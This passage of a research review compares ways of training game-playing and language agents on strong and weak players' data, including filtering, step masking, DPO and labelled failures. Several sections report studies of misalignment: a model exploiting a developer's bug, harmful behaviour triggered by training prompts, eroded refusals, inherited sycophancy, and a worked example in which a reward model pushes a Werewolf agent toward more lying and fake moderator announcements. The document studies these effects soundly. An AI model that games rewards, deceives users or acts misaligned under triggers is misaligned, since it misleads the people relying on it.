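A separate test of dataset size supports this. Mathieu and colleagues trained agents to imitate smaller numbers of recordings, repeating the recordings so that every agent had the same amount of training. With a tenth of the recordings, about 280,000, the win rate was close to the best. With fewer, it fell significantly because the agents overfitted. The filter at 6000 kept only 2.3% of the recordings, and dropping the losses halved that. A developer with millions of games can therefore use a moderate filter and still have enough data, but a strict filter works better as a second stage of training, after the agent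 has learned from everyone's games.

Each figure in the table comes from a single trained agent, so small differences may be due to chance. The agent behind the 84% figure received the player's rating as an input during training, and the researchers set this input to its highest value when the agent played. The 84% is therefore a result for imitation conditioned on rating, not for plain cloning.

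The result of a game was much less useful as a label. When the researchers gave the agent the final result as an input and then asked it to play like a winner, the request seemed to have no effect. One likely reason is that the platform pairs players of similar rating, so weak players win about as often as strong ones. Mathieu and colleagues point out that a weak player who has just beaten another weak player would still almost always lose to a professional who has just lost to another professional.

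### Using losing games without copying them

The same study also found a way to learn from losses. Its offline actor-critic agent starts as a cloned policy, and training then has two parts:

1. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the final result from each recorded position, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. The policy goes through the recordings again. An action becomes more probable if the critic's prediction rises after it and less probable if the prediction falls.

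Leaving aside discounting and a correction for how far the policy has drifted, an action that raises the prediction from 0.10 to 0.25 is a positive example with a weight of +0.15. An action that lowers it from 0.10 to −0.10 is a negative example with a weight of −0.20. These labels apply regardless of the player's rating or whether the player won.

This agent reached an Elo rating of 1548, compared with 1485 for cloning followed by fine-tuning on top wins and 1380 for cloning alone. Its 63-point lead over the best filter was modest, equivalent to an expected score of about 0.59.

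The method was also fragile, because the critic had to keep predicting results for the recorded players. When the researchers let the critic track the changing policy instead, the win rate rose at first and then fell. Methods that estimate a separate value for every possible action did no better than cloning, and one of them, deep Q-learning, never beat the built-in bot. StarCraft offers about 10^26 possible actions at each step, so the recordings contain almost none of the actions these methods must score.

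The approach worked in Pokémon battles, which offer only nine actions per turn. In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) reconstructed 475,000 online battles between people of all levels, including casual players. Their critic estimates each action's advantage, which is its value minus the average value of the actions the policy would choose. In one version, the policy clones an action only if its advantage is above zero. If the policy's usual choices average 0.50, a switch to another Pokémon with an estimated value of 0.55 stays in the training data, while an attack worth 0.45 drops out even if the player went on to win.

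Policies trained this way clearly beat cloned policies of the same kind. Other versions, including one that gives poor actions a small weight instead of none, did about as well. The largest policy trained only on human battles had an estimated 41% to 58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent on the public platform, depending on the edition of the game. Later agents reached the top 10% of active players, but they had also trained on millions of battles between artificial players.

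This is some of the best evidence about weak human players, because the records include beginners' games and nobody had to discard them. It doesn't show that beginners' actions work as negative examples, since the simplest version of the method only drops poor actions. The method depends on a critic that can estimate the value of a single action, which is far easier with nine choices per turn than with the open-ended speeches of Werewolf.

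### SearchBot: keeping above-average players

Gray, Lerer and colleagues used a rating filter for SearchBot, an agent that plays the board game Diplomacy (*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, 2020). Seven players give secret, simultaneous orders to armies and fleets on a map of Europe. In the no-press version, they can't talk, but they still need to support one another's moves to get ahead.

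The researchers computed their own ratings from the records. They gave each player a number s and compared every two players in a game. If player i finished better than player j, the loss was:

−log σ( s_i − s_j )

The ratings are fitted with the pairwise loss used for reward models, applied to players instead of actions, with a penalty that keeps the ratings from growing too large. One game between seven people provides up to 21 comparisons, so the ratings use much more information than who won. Gray and colleagues found them more plausible than Elo ratings. They then trained the policy only on the actions of players with above-average ratings and discarded those of weaker players.

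An earlier agent, DipNet, filtered by outcome instead, learning only from players who finished with at least 7 of the map's 34 supply centres. Gray and colleagues call this sensible for an agent that simply plays, but it is a problem for one that looks ahead. SearchBot chooses its orders by predicting what all seven players will do, including those about to lose. A model trained only on winners would have few examples of how people act in a losing position. The rating filter avoids this gap by keeping good players' losing games, although the model may still overestimate how well weak opponents will play. A Werewolf agent must likewise predict how a confused villager will vote, even if it should never vote that way itself.

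SearchBot scored 26.6% in anonymous games against people, where the average is 14.3%, and ranked 17th of 901 players. This is weak evidence for the filter, because much of SearchBot's strength came from search: against six copies of DipNet, the cloned policy scored 20.2% on its own and 51.1% with search. Gray and colleagues also changed the network and the set of games, so the filter's contribution to the 20.2% score is unknown.

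### When strong language models fail

For language agents, the trajectories that outcome filtering discards are usually failed attempts by a stronger teacher model. The studies disagree about whether discarding them helps.

*Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate a stronger Qwen model's attempts at command-line tasks. On the easier tasks, where the stronger model succeeded 72% of the time, training on all the attempts led to a score of 56.0%, and training on only the successes led to 56.4%. On harder tasks, where the stronger model succeeded 49% of the time, dropping the failures raised the score from 53.2% to 55.4% with half the data. Scores varied by two or three points between test runs, so even the second difference is small.

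*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) found the reverse on similar tasks. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 12.4% after training on all 264,207 of the teacher's trajectories and 5.1% after training on only the 83,448 successful ones. The paper attributes the lower score to the loss of data and of examples that show how to recover from errors. But the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because training on 139,841 unfiltered trajectories from one of the two task sources also gave 12.4%, while training on 124,366 from the other gave only 6.2%. The filter may have changed the mix of tasks as well as removing failures.

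The fairest comparisons keep the amount of data equal. *ClawTrack* (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen model on 5,000 trajectories from leading models. On a measure that allows three attempts per task, the models scored 10 to 19 points higher when trained on the trajectories rated best for how the agent worked than when trained on successful ones chosen at random. Successful attempts therefore differ a lot in how useful they are to copy. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) explains that this is because cloning treats every step as a target, so the model learns to copy invented reasoning and pointless loops even when the final program passes its tests.

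*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) combined the two kinds of filter for agents that fine-tune other models. Filtering only by result gave a score of 26.1, only by behaviour 30.7, and by both 53.3. This study and *ClawTrack* suggest that a developer who can judge the steps of an attempt should do so even when the attempt succeeded.

Strict filtering also needs enough data to choose from. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that doubling a set of 500 coding trajectories reduced a model's prediction error by about 12.7%, whereas choosing the better ones reduced it by less than 1%. With 2,000 trajectories, choosing the better ones reduced it by 3.6%. Prediction error is only a proxy for solving tasks, but the pattern matches the StarCraft results.

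In one comparison in *Terminal-Universe*, the choice of player mattered far more than whether each attempt succeeded. The model's average score was 47.0% before any training. It fell to 36.7% when the model was trained to clone the trajectories that the tasks originally came from, which various weaker agents had recorded. It rose to 52.1% when the model instead cloned a stronger teacher's new attempts at the recovered tasks, including the failed ones.

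### Masking the harmful steps

A developer can also keep a failed trajectory but skip the bad steps. Cloning normally minimises the sum of −log π(a|s) over all steps, where π(a|s) is the probability the policy gives to the recorded action. Giving each step a weight w covers the main options:

loss = Σ w × ( −log π(a|s) )

Giving a step a weight of 1 trains the model to imitate it. A weight of 0 masks the step, so training neither encourages nor discourages it, and a negative weight makes it a negative example. Discarding a trajectory is equivalent to giving all its steps a weight of 0. A masked step still appears in the history of later steps. So if an agent edits the wrong file and then undoes the edit, masking only the edit lets the model learn to undo the mistake without learning to make it.

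In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) tested masking on agents that repair software. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model using 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories by a strong teacher. A critic model, Claude 4 Sonnet, labelled each step as good, unnecessary or harmful without being told whether the attempt had succeeded, and the researchers masked the steps it labelled harmful. The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

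| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failed trajectories | 28.5% |
| Failed, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| Successful and failed | 28.5% |
| Successful | 30.9% |
| Successful, and failed with harmful steps masked | 32.2% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

Cloning only failed trajectories took the model from 7.0% to 28.5%, which is 90% of the gain from cloning successful ones. The critic's labels help explain this, since the critic marked only 7.1% of the steps in failed trajectories as harmful, against 4.1% in successful ones. Using whole trajectories like these as negative examples would have trained the model to avoid behaviour that was mostly worth copying. But these failures came from a strong teacher, and a weak player's would probably contain many more bad steps.

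Masking improved on cloning only the successes by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), even though the critic was poor. On 444 steps that the researchers labelled by hand, the critic chose the correct label out of three 58.6% of the time. When it labelled a step harmful, it was right 60% of the time, and it found only 28% of the harmful steps. If those rates hold across the whole dataset, about 15% of the steps in failed trajectories were harmful. Slinko and colleagues counted at most 24% by hand in a sample of 20 trajectories.

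Masking steps in the successful trajectories as well lowered the result from 32.2% to 29.4%. This may be because harmful steps are rarer there, so a larger share of the steps the critic flags are good ones, and masking removes them. But the comparison used few training runs, and results varied by about a percentage point between random seeds.

More reliable labels can make masking worthwhile even in good trajectories. *SWE-Lego* (2026) masked steps in expert demonstrations when the terminal returned an error message, such as one for an invalid command. It didn't mask steps where the agent caused an error on purpose, for example by running a test to reproduce a bug. Because the environment identified the mistakes, the method didn't depend on labels from another model. The masking improved the trained model by more than 2 points.

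### Recovering useful actions from failed attempts

Exploring Expert Failures (EEF), a method from Lan and colleagues, checks whether a step helps their agent succeed, rather than having a critic judge whether it looks useful. Their expert, GPT-4, solved only about 35% of the WebShop training tasks, so filtering by outcome leaves no demonstrations for the other 65%, which tend to be the hard ones. Yet the failed attempts often contain skills those tasks need, such as looking at the next page of products when nothing on the first one fits.

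EEF works as follows:

1. The agent, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, clones the expert's successful trajectories.
2. It attempts every training task from the start, and also takes over from the expert at five evenly spaced points in each expert trajectory.
3. If it succeeds after taking over, the expert's actions up to that point count as useful, at least when the agent had no solution of its own.
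4. If it succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably did something harmful in between. The later point becomes a position to recover from.
5. The agent clones a solution for each task and each recovery position, where one exists. Training masks everything before a recovery position, so the agent learns the recovery but not the mistake.

Suppose an expert searches well, opens the page for the wrong lamp, returns to the search results and then gets stuck. If the agent fails when it takes over on the wrong page but succeeds when it takes over after the return, EEF would teach it to go back to the search results.

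The table shows the share of test tasks each method solved. The two WebShop columns use the same environment with different numbers of expert trajectories.

| Method | WebShop, 11,338 | WebShop, 2,835 | ScienceWorld, 2,120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all expert trajectories | 37.2% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| Cloning successes only | 46.4% | 39.6% | 61.0% |
| Cloning all, with failures marked in the prompt | 37.2% | 40.4% | 54.0% |
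| ETO, which contrasts whole trajectories | 42.0% | 37.8% | 57.5% |
| Cloning the expert's and the agent's successes | 53.6% | 41.4% | 62.5% |
| EEF, GPT-4 trajectories | 58.4% | 46.8% | 68.5% |
| EEF, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 trajectories | 62.0% | 50.0% | – |

Cloning only the successful trajectories beat cloning all of them by 9 points with the larger WebShop set, but tied with it on the smaller one, where the filter left only 1,045 trajectories. In all three columns, contrasting whole trajectories was worse than discarding the failures. This differs from Song and colleagues' results for ETO, perhaps because Lan and colleagues used another base model and made ScienceWorld harder by forbidding the agent to teleport.

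EEF beat the best success-only method by 5 to 6 points in each column, with both methods using six attempts per task in each round. In a separate test on the smaller WebShop set, ordinary practice stayed below 40% even with 11 attempts per task, while EEF reached 40% with two. The gain therefore came from where the agent started, not just from extra practice.

The last row uses a weaker player, GPT-3.5, which solves 23.2% of the test tasks, compared with GPT-4's 35.6%. Its trajectories cost about a thirtieth as much, and adding them raised the agent's success rate by more than 3 points on both WebShop sets. The agent also made more attempts in this version, 11 per task instead of 6, but for the same number of attempts it learned more by exploring GPT-3.5's trajectories than GPT-4's. Lan and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent had already learned from GPT-4. GPT-3.5's trajectories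 provided new positions to explore, and EEF copied only the actions that led to success.

EEF needs a clear test of success and an environment that can restart from any position. Werewolf can restart this way if all the players are models, but its results are noisy. A developer would need roughly 200 games from each position to tell a 50% chance of winning from a 60% chance.

### When to discard, mask or contrast

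The earlier example with four moves allows a direct comparison. A is the best move, B is sound, C is an error typical of weak players, and D is a rare blunder. With the same figures as before, unlimited data and equal numbers of records from each group, the trained policies would win as follows:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Clone both groups | 55.0% |
| Clone both groups' wins | 56.4% |
| Clone strong players | 57.2% |
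| Clone strong players, masking errors with a critic as accurate as Claude was | 57.7% |
| Clone strong players' wins | 58.3% |
| Clone strong players, then contrast them with weak players (β = 1) | 58.8% |
| Clone strong players, masking every C and D | 59.3% |

Contrast does better than the filters in this example, but perfect masking does better than contrast because it removes D, which both groups play equally often. The example favors the outcome filters because one move decides the game, and their advantage would shrink in a longer game. It also favors contrast because both groups face the same position, so nothing besides the moves themselves shows which group they came from.

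Mistaking a sound step for a harmful one does more damage when the developer uses it as a negative example than when they discard or mask it. If the step is discarded or masked, the agent loses one good example and can often learn the same thing elsewhere, whereas using it as a negative example trains the agent to avoid it. The critic Slinko and colleagues used was wrong about two of every five steps it labeled harmful. That was good enough for masking, but a critic like it would be a risky source of negative examples.

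Discarding weak play is a sensible default when the developer knows only the player's rating or the final result and has plenty of strong play. The StarCraft results support using a loose filter first and a strict one for fine-tuning. Masking suits trajectories that are mostly good, such as a strong model's failures, if there is a way to locate at least some of the mistakes.

Contrastive training is worth the risk for mistakes that the agent keeps making after cloning, because masking doesn't directly train the agent to avoid them. It needs either reliable labels for individual steps, or strong and weak players who differ clearly in skill and face similar positions. For a Werewolf agent, a vote against a player whom the Seer has truthfully cleared could be a negative example, but a beginner's whole losing game should not be.

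## Whether a model can learn bad behaviour from negative examples

Using beginners' actions as negative examples could teach an agent to play like a beginner. The risk depends mostly on whether the developer trains the agent itself on those actions or only the reward model.

### Where weak play enters the training

Suppose the weak Seer's "I have nothing to report" is in the training data. The table shows how each method directly changes the policy's probability of producing this sentence.

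| Method | Direct effect on the sentence's probability |
|---|---|
| Cloning strong and weak play | Raises it |
| Cloning weak play under a label | Raises it when the label is present |
| DPO, with the sentence as the rejected output | Lowers it relative to the preferred output |
| Reinforcement learning against a separate reward model | None, unless the policy generates the sentence itself |

With a separate reward model, the policy generates its own sentences and gets a score for each, so the weak Seer's words are never its training target. It can still learn bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly, but only if it generates that behaviour first.

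DPO updates the policy's weights using the weak Seer's sentence. The update is meant to make the sentence less likely, but it may also store information about the sentence in the weights, or move probability to another sentence that is just as bad.

### Text that a model saw only as a negative example

To avoid a particular text, a model has to recognise it, and it might later reproduce what it has learned to recognise. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested this with random passwords in place of a weak player's actions. Each password was a string of 16 tokens drawn from 26 possible ones. Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, went through three phases of training:

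1. It learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO trained it to prefer random passwords to 2,560 forbidden ones after the same word. Each forbidden password appeared 60 times. Roger froze the second half of the network during this phase.
3. Cloning trained it to write 95% of the forbidden passwords after the word "reverse", while DPO continued to train it against forbidden passwords after "regular".

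The other 5%, or 128 passwords, appeared only as rejected examples. After the word "reverse", the model still gave their tokens an average probability 13% above chance, about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. This makes a whole password about seven times as likely as chance, but the probability is still far too low for anyone to guess it. The 13% figure is the peak during the third phase, but random passwords stayed slightly below chance on the same measure, so picking the peak doesn't explain the result.

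Roger suggests that one part of the network detects a forbidden password and another part raises or lowers the password's probability depending on the word before it. The third phase taught the model to raise the probability of most forbidden passwords after "reverse", and this carried over to the remaining ones.

The effect disappeared when Roger removed the two words or trained the whole network instead of freezing part of it. It appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when the held-out passwords made up less than a quarter of the forbidden ones. There seems to be no published replication with larger models, so it is unclear whether the effect grows with size.

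The experiment shows that a model can reproduce text it has seen only as a negative example. It is weak evidence that an agent will pick up beginners' mistakes this way, because the experiment trained the model to produce most of its negative examples in another context, which few developers would do. Most beginners' mistakes also contain nothing new to the agent. For example, it could already say "I have nothing to report". The risk is greater for information the agent lacks. Roger gives the example of a bug that an AI system has exploited in its developer's code. Training against the exploit could make the model memorise the bug.

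### How DPO can make the good action less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how far training has widened the gap between the two outputs, so the loss can fall while both outputs become less likely. If the policy starts with the probabilities in the first column below, training could lead to either of the other two columns.

| Seer's speech | Before | Intended result | Unintended result |
|---|---|---|---|
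| Strong Seer's announcement | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Weak Seer's "nothing to report" | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Anything else | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.79 |

In both results, the announcement is 20 times as likely as the weak Seer's reply, so the loss is the same (0.57 if β is 0.1, down from 0.69). But in the last column, the agent makes the announcement half as often as before, and four times out of five it says something nobody labelled.

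Training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They found it even when they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most. Sometimes the change is harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the main gains went to variants such as the lowercase "yes".

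A simplified calculation shows how "Yes" can gain when a model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never". Suppose the model places words on a scale from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. Training moves the model in the direction of the preferred word minus the rejected one, which is −2 − (−3) = +1, or towards agreement. "Yes" gains the most because it is furthest in that direction. Razin and colleagues prove a similar rule for real models, which represent each word with a long list of numbers. The more alike the preferred and rejected words are, the more their common meaning cancels out, and the less the remaining direction has to do with the preferred word.

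Training on longer responses can cause the same problem. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, each on pairs of its own responses. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. After training, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

Training on only the 5% of pairs whose responses differed most in their internal representations prevented the fall in refusals. Adding a cloning term for the preferred response also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less.

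These experiments did not use a weak player, but strong and weak players also produce many similar pairs, such as two accurate summaries of yesterday's votes. Similar pairs should be most common when the players are nearly equal in skill, which may help explain why the probabilities of both answers fell when Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer a 72B model's answers to a 32B model's. Similarity also complicates the advice to take both actions from the same source, since removing source cues makes the actions more alike.

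A separate reward model avoids the problem while it learns from the pairs. Its scores don't have to add up to 1, so lowering the score of one speech doesn't automatically raise all the others.

### Why the effect depends on the method and phase of training

Negative examples seem to have different effects in DPO and in reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected responses from fully trained models. For each saved checkpoint, they then calculated whether the positive and negative parts of the update made those responses more or less likely. The negative examples were rejected responses or the model's own low-scoring ones.

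In DPO, the preferred responses accounted for most of the change in the model's behaviour on prompts like those used in training. On prompts from another dataset, the preferred responses moved the model towards its final behaviour early in training, and the rejected responses did so later. Removing the rejected responses early on lowered the model's win rate, as did removing the preferred ones later, even though each was moving the model away from its final behaviour at the time. The preferred and rejected responses therefore seem to limit each other's effects.

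The researchers also studied PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods in which the model generates new responses throughout training. In both, low-scoring responses consistently pulled the model away from its final behaviour. The researchers think this keeps the model trying alternatives, but they can't tell from their measurement whether those alternatives are better.

Reinforcement learning can also correct displaced probability, because the agent generates new responses during training. If making one bad speech less likely makes another more likely, the agent will soon generate the second speech, and training can make that less likely too, provided the reward model gives it a low score. DPO on fixed pairs cannot make this correction, because the second speech never appears in the data.

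### Cloning failures under a label

Negative-aware training deliberately trains a model to imitate failed attempts, but labels them as failures. In *NAT*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 attempt school maths problems with a calculator. They added a request for a correct solution to the prompt of each successful attempt, and a request for an incorrect solution to the prompt of each failed one. They then trained smaller Llama 2 models to imitate all the attempts, and always asked the trained models for a correct solution. The negative examples therefore came from a more capable model than the ones being trained.

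*Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, reports these average scores on four sets of maths problems. The last two columns show the scores with 10,000 failures added to the successes.

| Model and number of successes | Successes only | Failures added, no label | Failures added, with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 2,000 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| 7B, 5,000 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
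| 13B, 2,000 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| 13B, 5,000 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

With 2,000 successes, most of the 7B model's gain came from adding the failures, and labelling them contributed only 1.2 points. With more successes and a larger model, adding unlabelled failures reduced performance, while adding labelled ones improved it slightly.

The wording of the labels hardly mattered. In one test, the average was 63.6 with the normal labels, 63.3 when the researchers swapped "correct" and "incorrect", and 64.0 with two random strings. The labels seem to work by separating the two kinds of attempt, whether or not their wording identifies the bad ones.

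The models picked up some bad behaviour. The 7B model trained on 2,000 successes called the calculator incorrectly 3.6% of the time. The rate rose to 10.5% with unlabelled failures and 7.9% with labelled ones. Labelling therefore prevented a little over a third of the extra errors. Accuracy on the same problems still rose from 35.6% to 46.9% with labelled failures, which the researchers attribute to better reasoning.

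Failures by a weaker model did more harm than good. When a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model supplied the 10,000 failures instead of GPT-3.5, the average fell from 55.9 to 52.7 with 2,000 successes and from 64.2 to 58.0 with 5,000. Both sets of failures had the same labels, so labelling didn't make the weaker model's failures safe to imitate. This is the most relevant result here for a developer with records of weak players, although the weak player was a model and the task was school maths.

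Labels also made little difference in Lan and colleagues' tests of shopping and science agents.

### When the label leaks

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related use of labels for safety. A developer adds a prompt requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples that show it, then leaves the prompt out when using the model. Because the prompt accounts for the behaviour in those examples, training is less likely to change how the model acts without the prompt.

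In one experiment, half of GPT-4.1's training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When none of the examples were labelled, the trained model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish examples were labelled with a prompt asking for Spanish, the trained model answered in French without that prompt. The second setup resembles a mixture of strong and weak play in which only the weak play is labelled, but languages are much easier to tell apart than good and bad moves.

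The results for harmful behaviour are less reassuring. Models trained to write insecure code often start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Including a prompt that described a malicious assistant during training greatly reduced this spread, but the models still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed. Tan and colleagues suggest this may be because the prompt described general malice rather than the coding habit. For a Werewolf agent, a label such as "a careless player" might limit general carelessness but leave the habit of hiding a check.

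A training prompt that keeps a behaviour out of ordinary use can also trigger it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful help with everything else. When they then asked it unrelated questions under the same prompt, 22% of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 12% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers, neither a similar prompt nor one with the opposite meaning had this effect, but in other experiments even opposite prompts triggered the unwanted behaviour.

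*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested an invented word as the label for unwanted behaviour, but the behaviour still appeared without it. The paper also reports that telling the model it was not in the labelled situation often failed to prevent the behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) found that the behaviour appeared less often without the label when clean examples had a variety of ordinary prompts in its place. A developer who labels weak play could likewise vary the prompts that accompany strong play.

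Training on an unlabelled mix of good and bad examples can also hide a problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. It gave almost no misaligned answers in standard tests, but 22% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a format resembling code. Similarly, an agent trained to imitate both strong and weak players could play well in most positions but play like a beginner in the bad positions that beginners get into. Its average win rate might not reveal this, so a developer should test it from those positions.

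Small models can even repeat a mistake they weren't trained on. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters on tasks such as calling software tools. After a model saw a failed call and its error message, the probability of repeating that call, relative to a fixed set of alternatives, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. Developers who put examples of weak play in an agent's prompt as warnings should therefore describe the mistakes instead of quoting them, at least for small models.

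### Why wrong reasoning can improve results elsewhere

Cloning attempts that reached the wrong answer sometimes works better than cloning correct ones. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected maths solutions from Qwen3-8B, a capable reasoning model, and separated them by whether the final answer was correct. They trained one copy of each student model to imitate the solutions with correct answers and another to imitate those with incorrect answers, with no labels. The table shows average scores in maths and in general reasoning, which the training data didn't cover.

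| Student | Maths, after correct solutions | Maths, after wrong solutions | General reasoning, after correct solutions | General reasoning, after wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 | 51.1 |

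Training on wrong solutions instead of correct ones made little consistent difference in maths but raised general reasoning scores by 10 to 15 points. Tian and colleagues explain that many wrong solutions contain valid steps and are more varied than correct ones. The student models fitted the wrong solutions more slowly, which may have kept the models from memorising a few standard solution patterns. Training on both kinds together improved general reasoning about as much, so a developer could keep the correct solutions and still get the benefit.

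But it is unclear how much bad reasoning the students imitated. A language model sorted 3,660 wrong maths solutions by type of error. It put 71% of them in a category called "Evaluation System", and only 195 under faulty logic and 27 under calculation. The name "Evaluation System" suggests a problem with how the answer was checked, in which case much of the reasoning may have been sound. Wrong answers also probably come from harder problems on average, and harder problems may be better training material whether or not the model solves them.

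A second experiment used questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where 47% of the wrong solutions had logical errors. Three of the models scored 3 to 4 points higher in maths when trained on the wrong solutions instead of the correct ones, but the two largest Qwen models gained nothing. The benefit was smaller where faulty logic was more common, though the training subject and the tests also changed.

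As in negative-aware training, the useful failures came from a capable model, so these results don't justify cloning beginners' games.

### Bad behaviour that strong players share

A separate reward model keeps weak players' words out of the policy's training, but it rewards whatever strong players do more often than weak ones. In social games, this includes deception, because strong players lie more skilfully and may lie more often.

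Suppose strong players who are secretly werewolves falsely claim to be the Seer in 30% of games, and weak ones do so in 10%. The ideal scores are:

- false claim: log(0.30 / 0.10) = +1.10
- no false claim: log(0.70 / 0.90) = −0.25

The reward model penalises honesty slightly because honesty is more typical of weak players. If the policy starts by imitating strong players and then trains on these scores with β at 1, its rate of false claims rises from 30%, which is the strong players' rate, to 62%.

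Lying is part of a werewolf's role, so a developer who only wants to win the game may not mind if the model learns to lie. The lying matters more if the same model will later negotiate contracts or advise customers. The experiments with insecure code show that a narrow bad habit can spread to other subjects, but they didn't involve games. The rules of Werewolf may limit the spread by making the lies acceptable, much as an inoculation prompt does. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest testing whether the lying spreads by using prompts that resemble the game, such as a negotiation in which each party has secret information.

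Blank and colleagues found that training a model to prefer a larger model's responses to a smaller one's made it give in to users more often, a fault it picked up from the larger, stronger model.

A bad habit that is equally common among strong and weak players scores about zero, as the rare blunder did in the four-move example. If players of every level bully quiet villagers into voting with them, the comparison won't discourage an agent from doing the same.

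The reward model's scores are harder to predict for behaviour that neither group shows. For example, a language model might write a fake announcement from the game's moderator saying that Player 3 has left the game. People sitting around a table could hardly do this, so the records would contain no examples. The reward model might give the message a high score because it sounds confident and well informed.

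Refreshing the negative examples with the agent's own recent actions, as InversePRM does, would lower the score of fake announcements once the agent started making them. It can also stop the agent from lying more often than strong players do, but it can't reduce lying below their rate, because the difference between the agent and strong players disappears when their rates match.

To discourage lying, the developer has to label lies as bad whoever tells them. In Werewolf, the program that runs the game has a record of every player's role, so it can detect a false claim to be the Seer. Subtracting 3 from the score of each such claim would lower the rate of false claims in the example from 62% to about 8%. Misleading hints that contain no false statement are harder to detect, and a person or another model would have to judge them.
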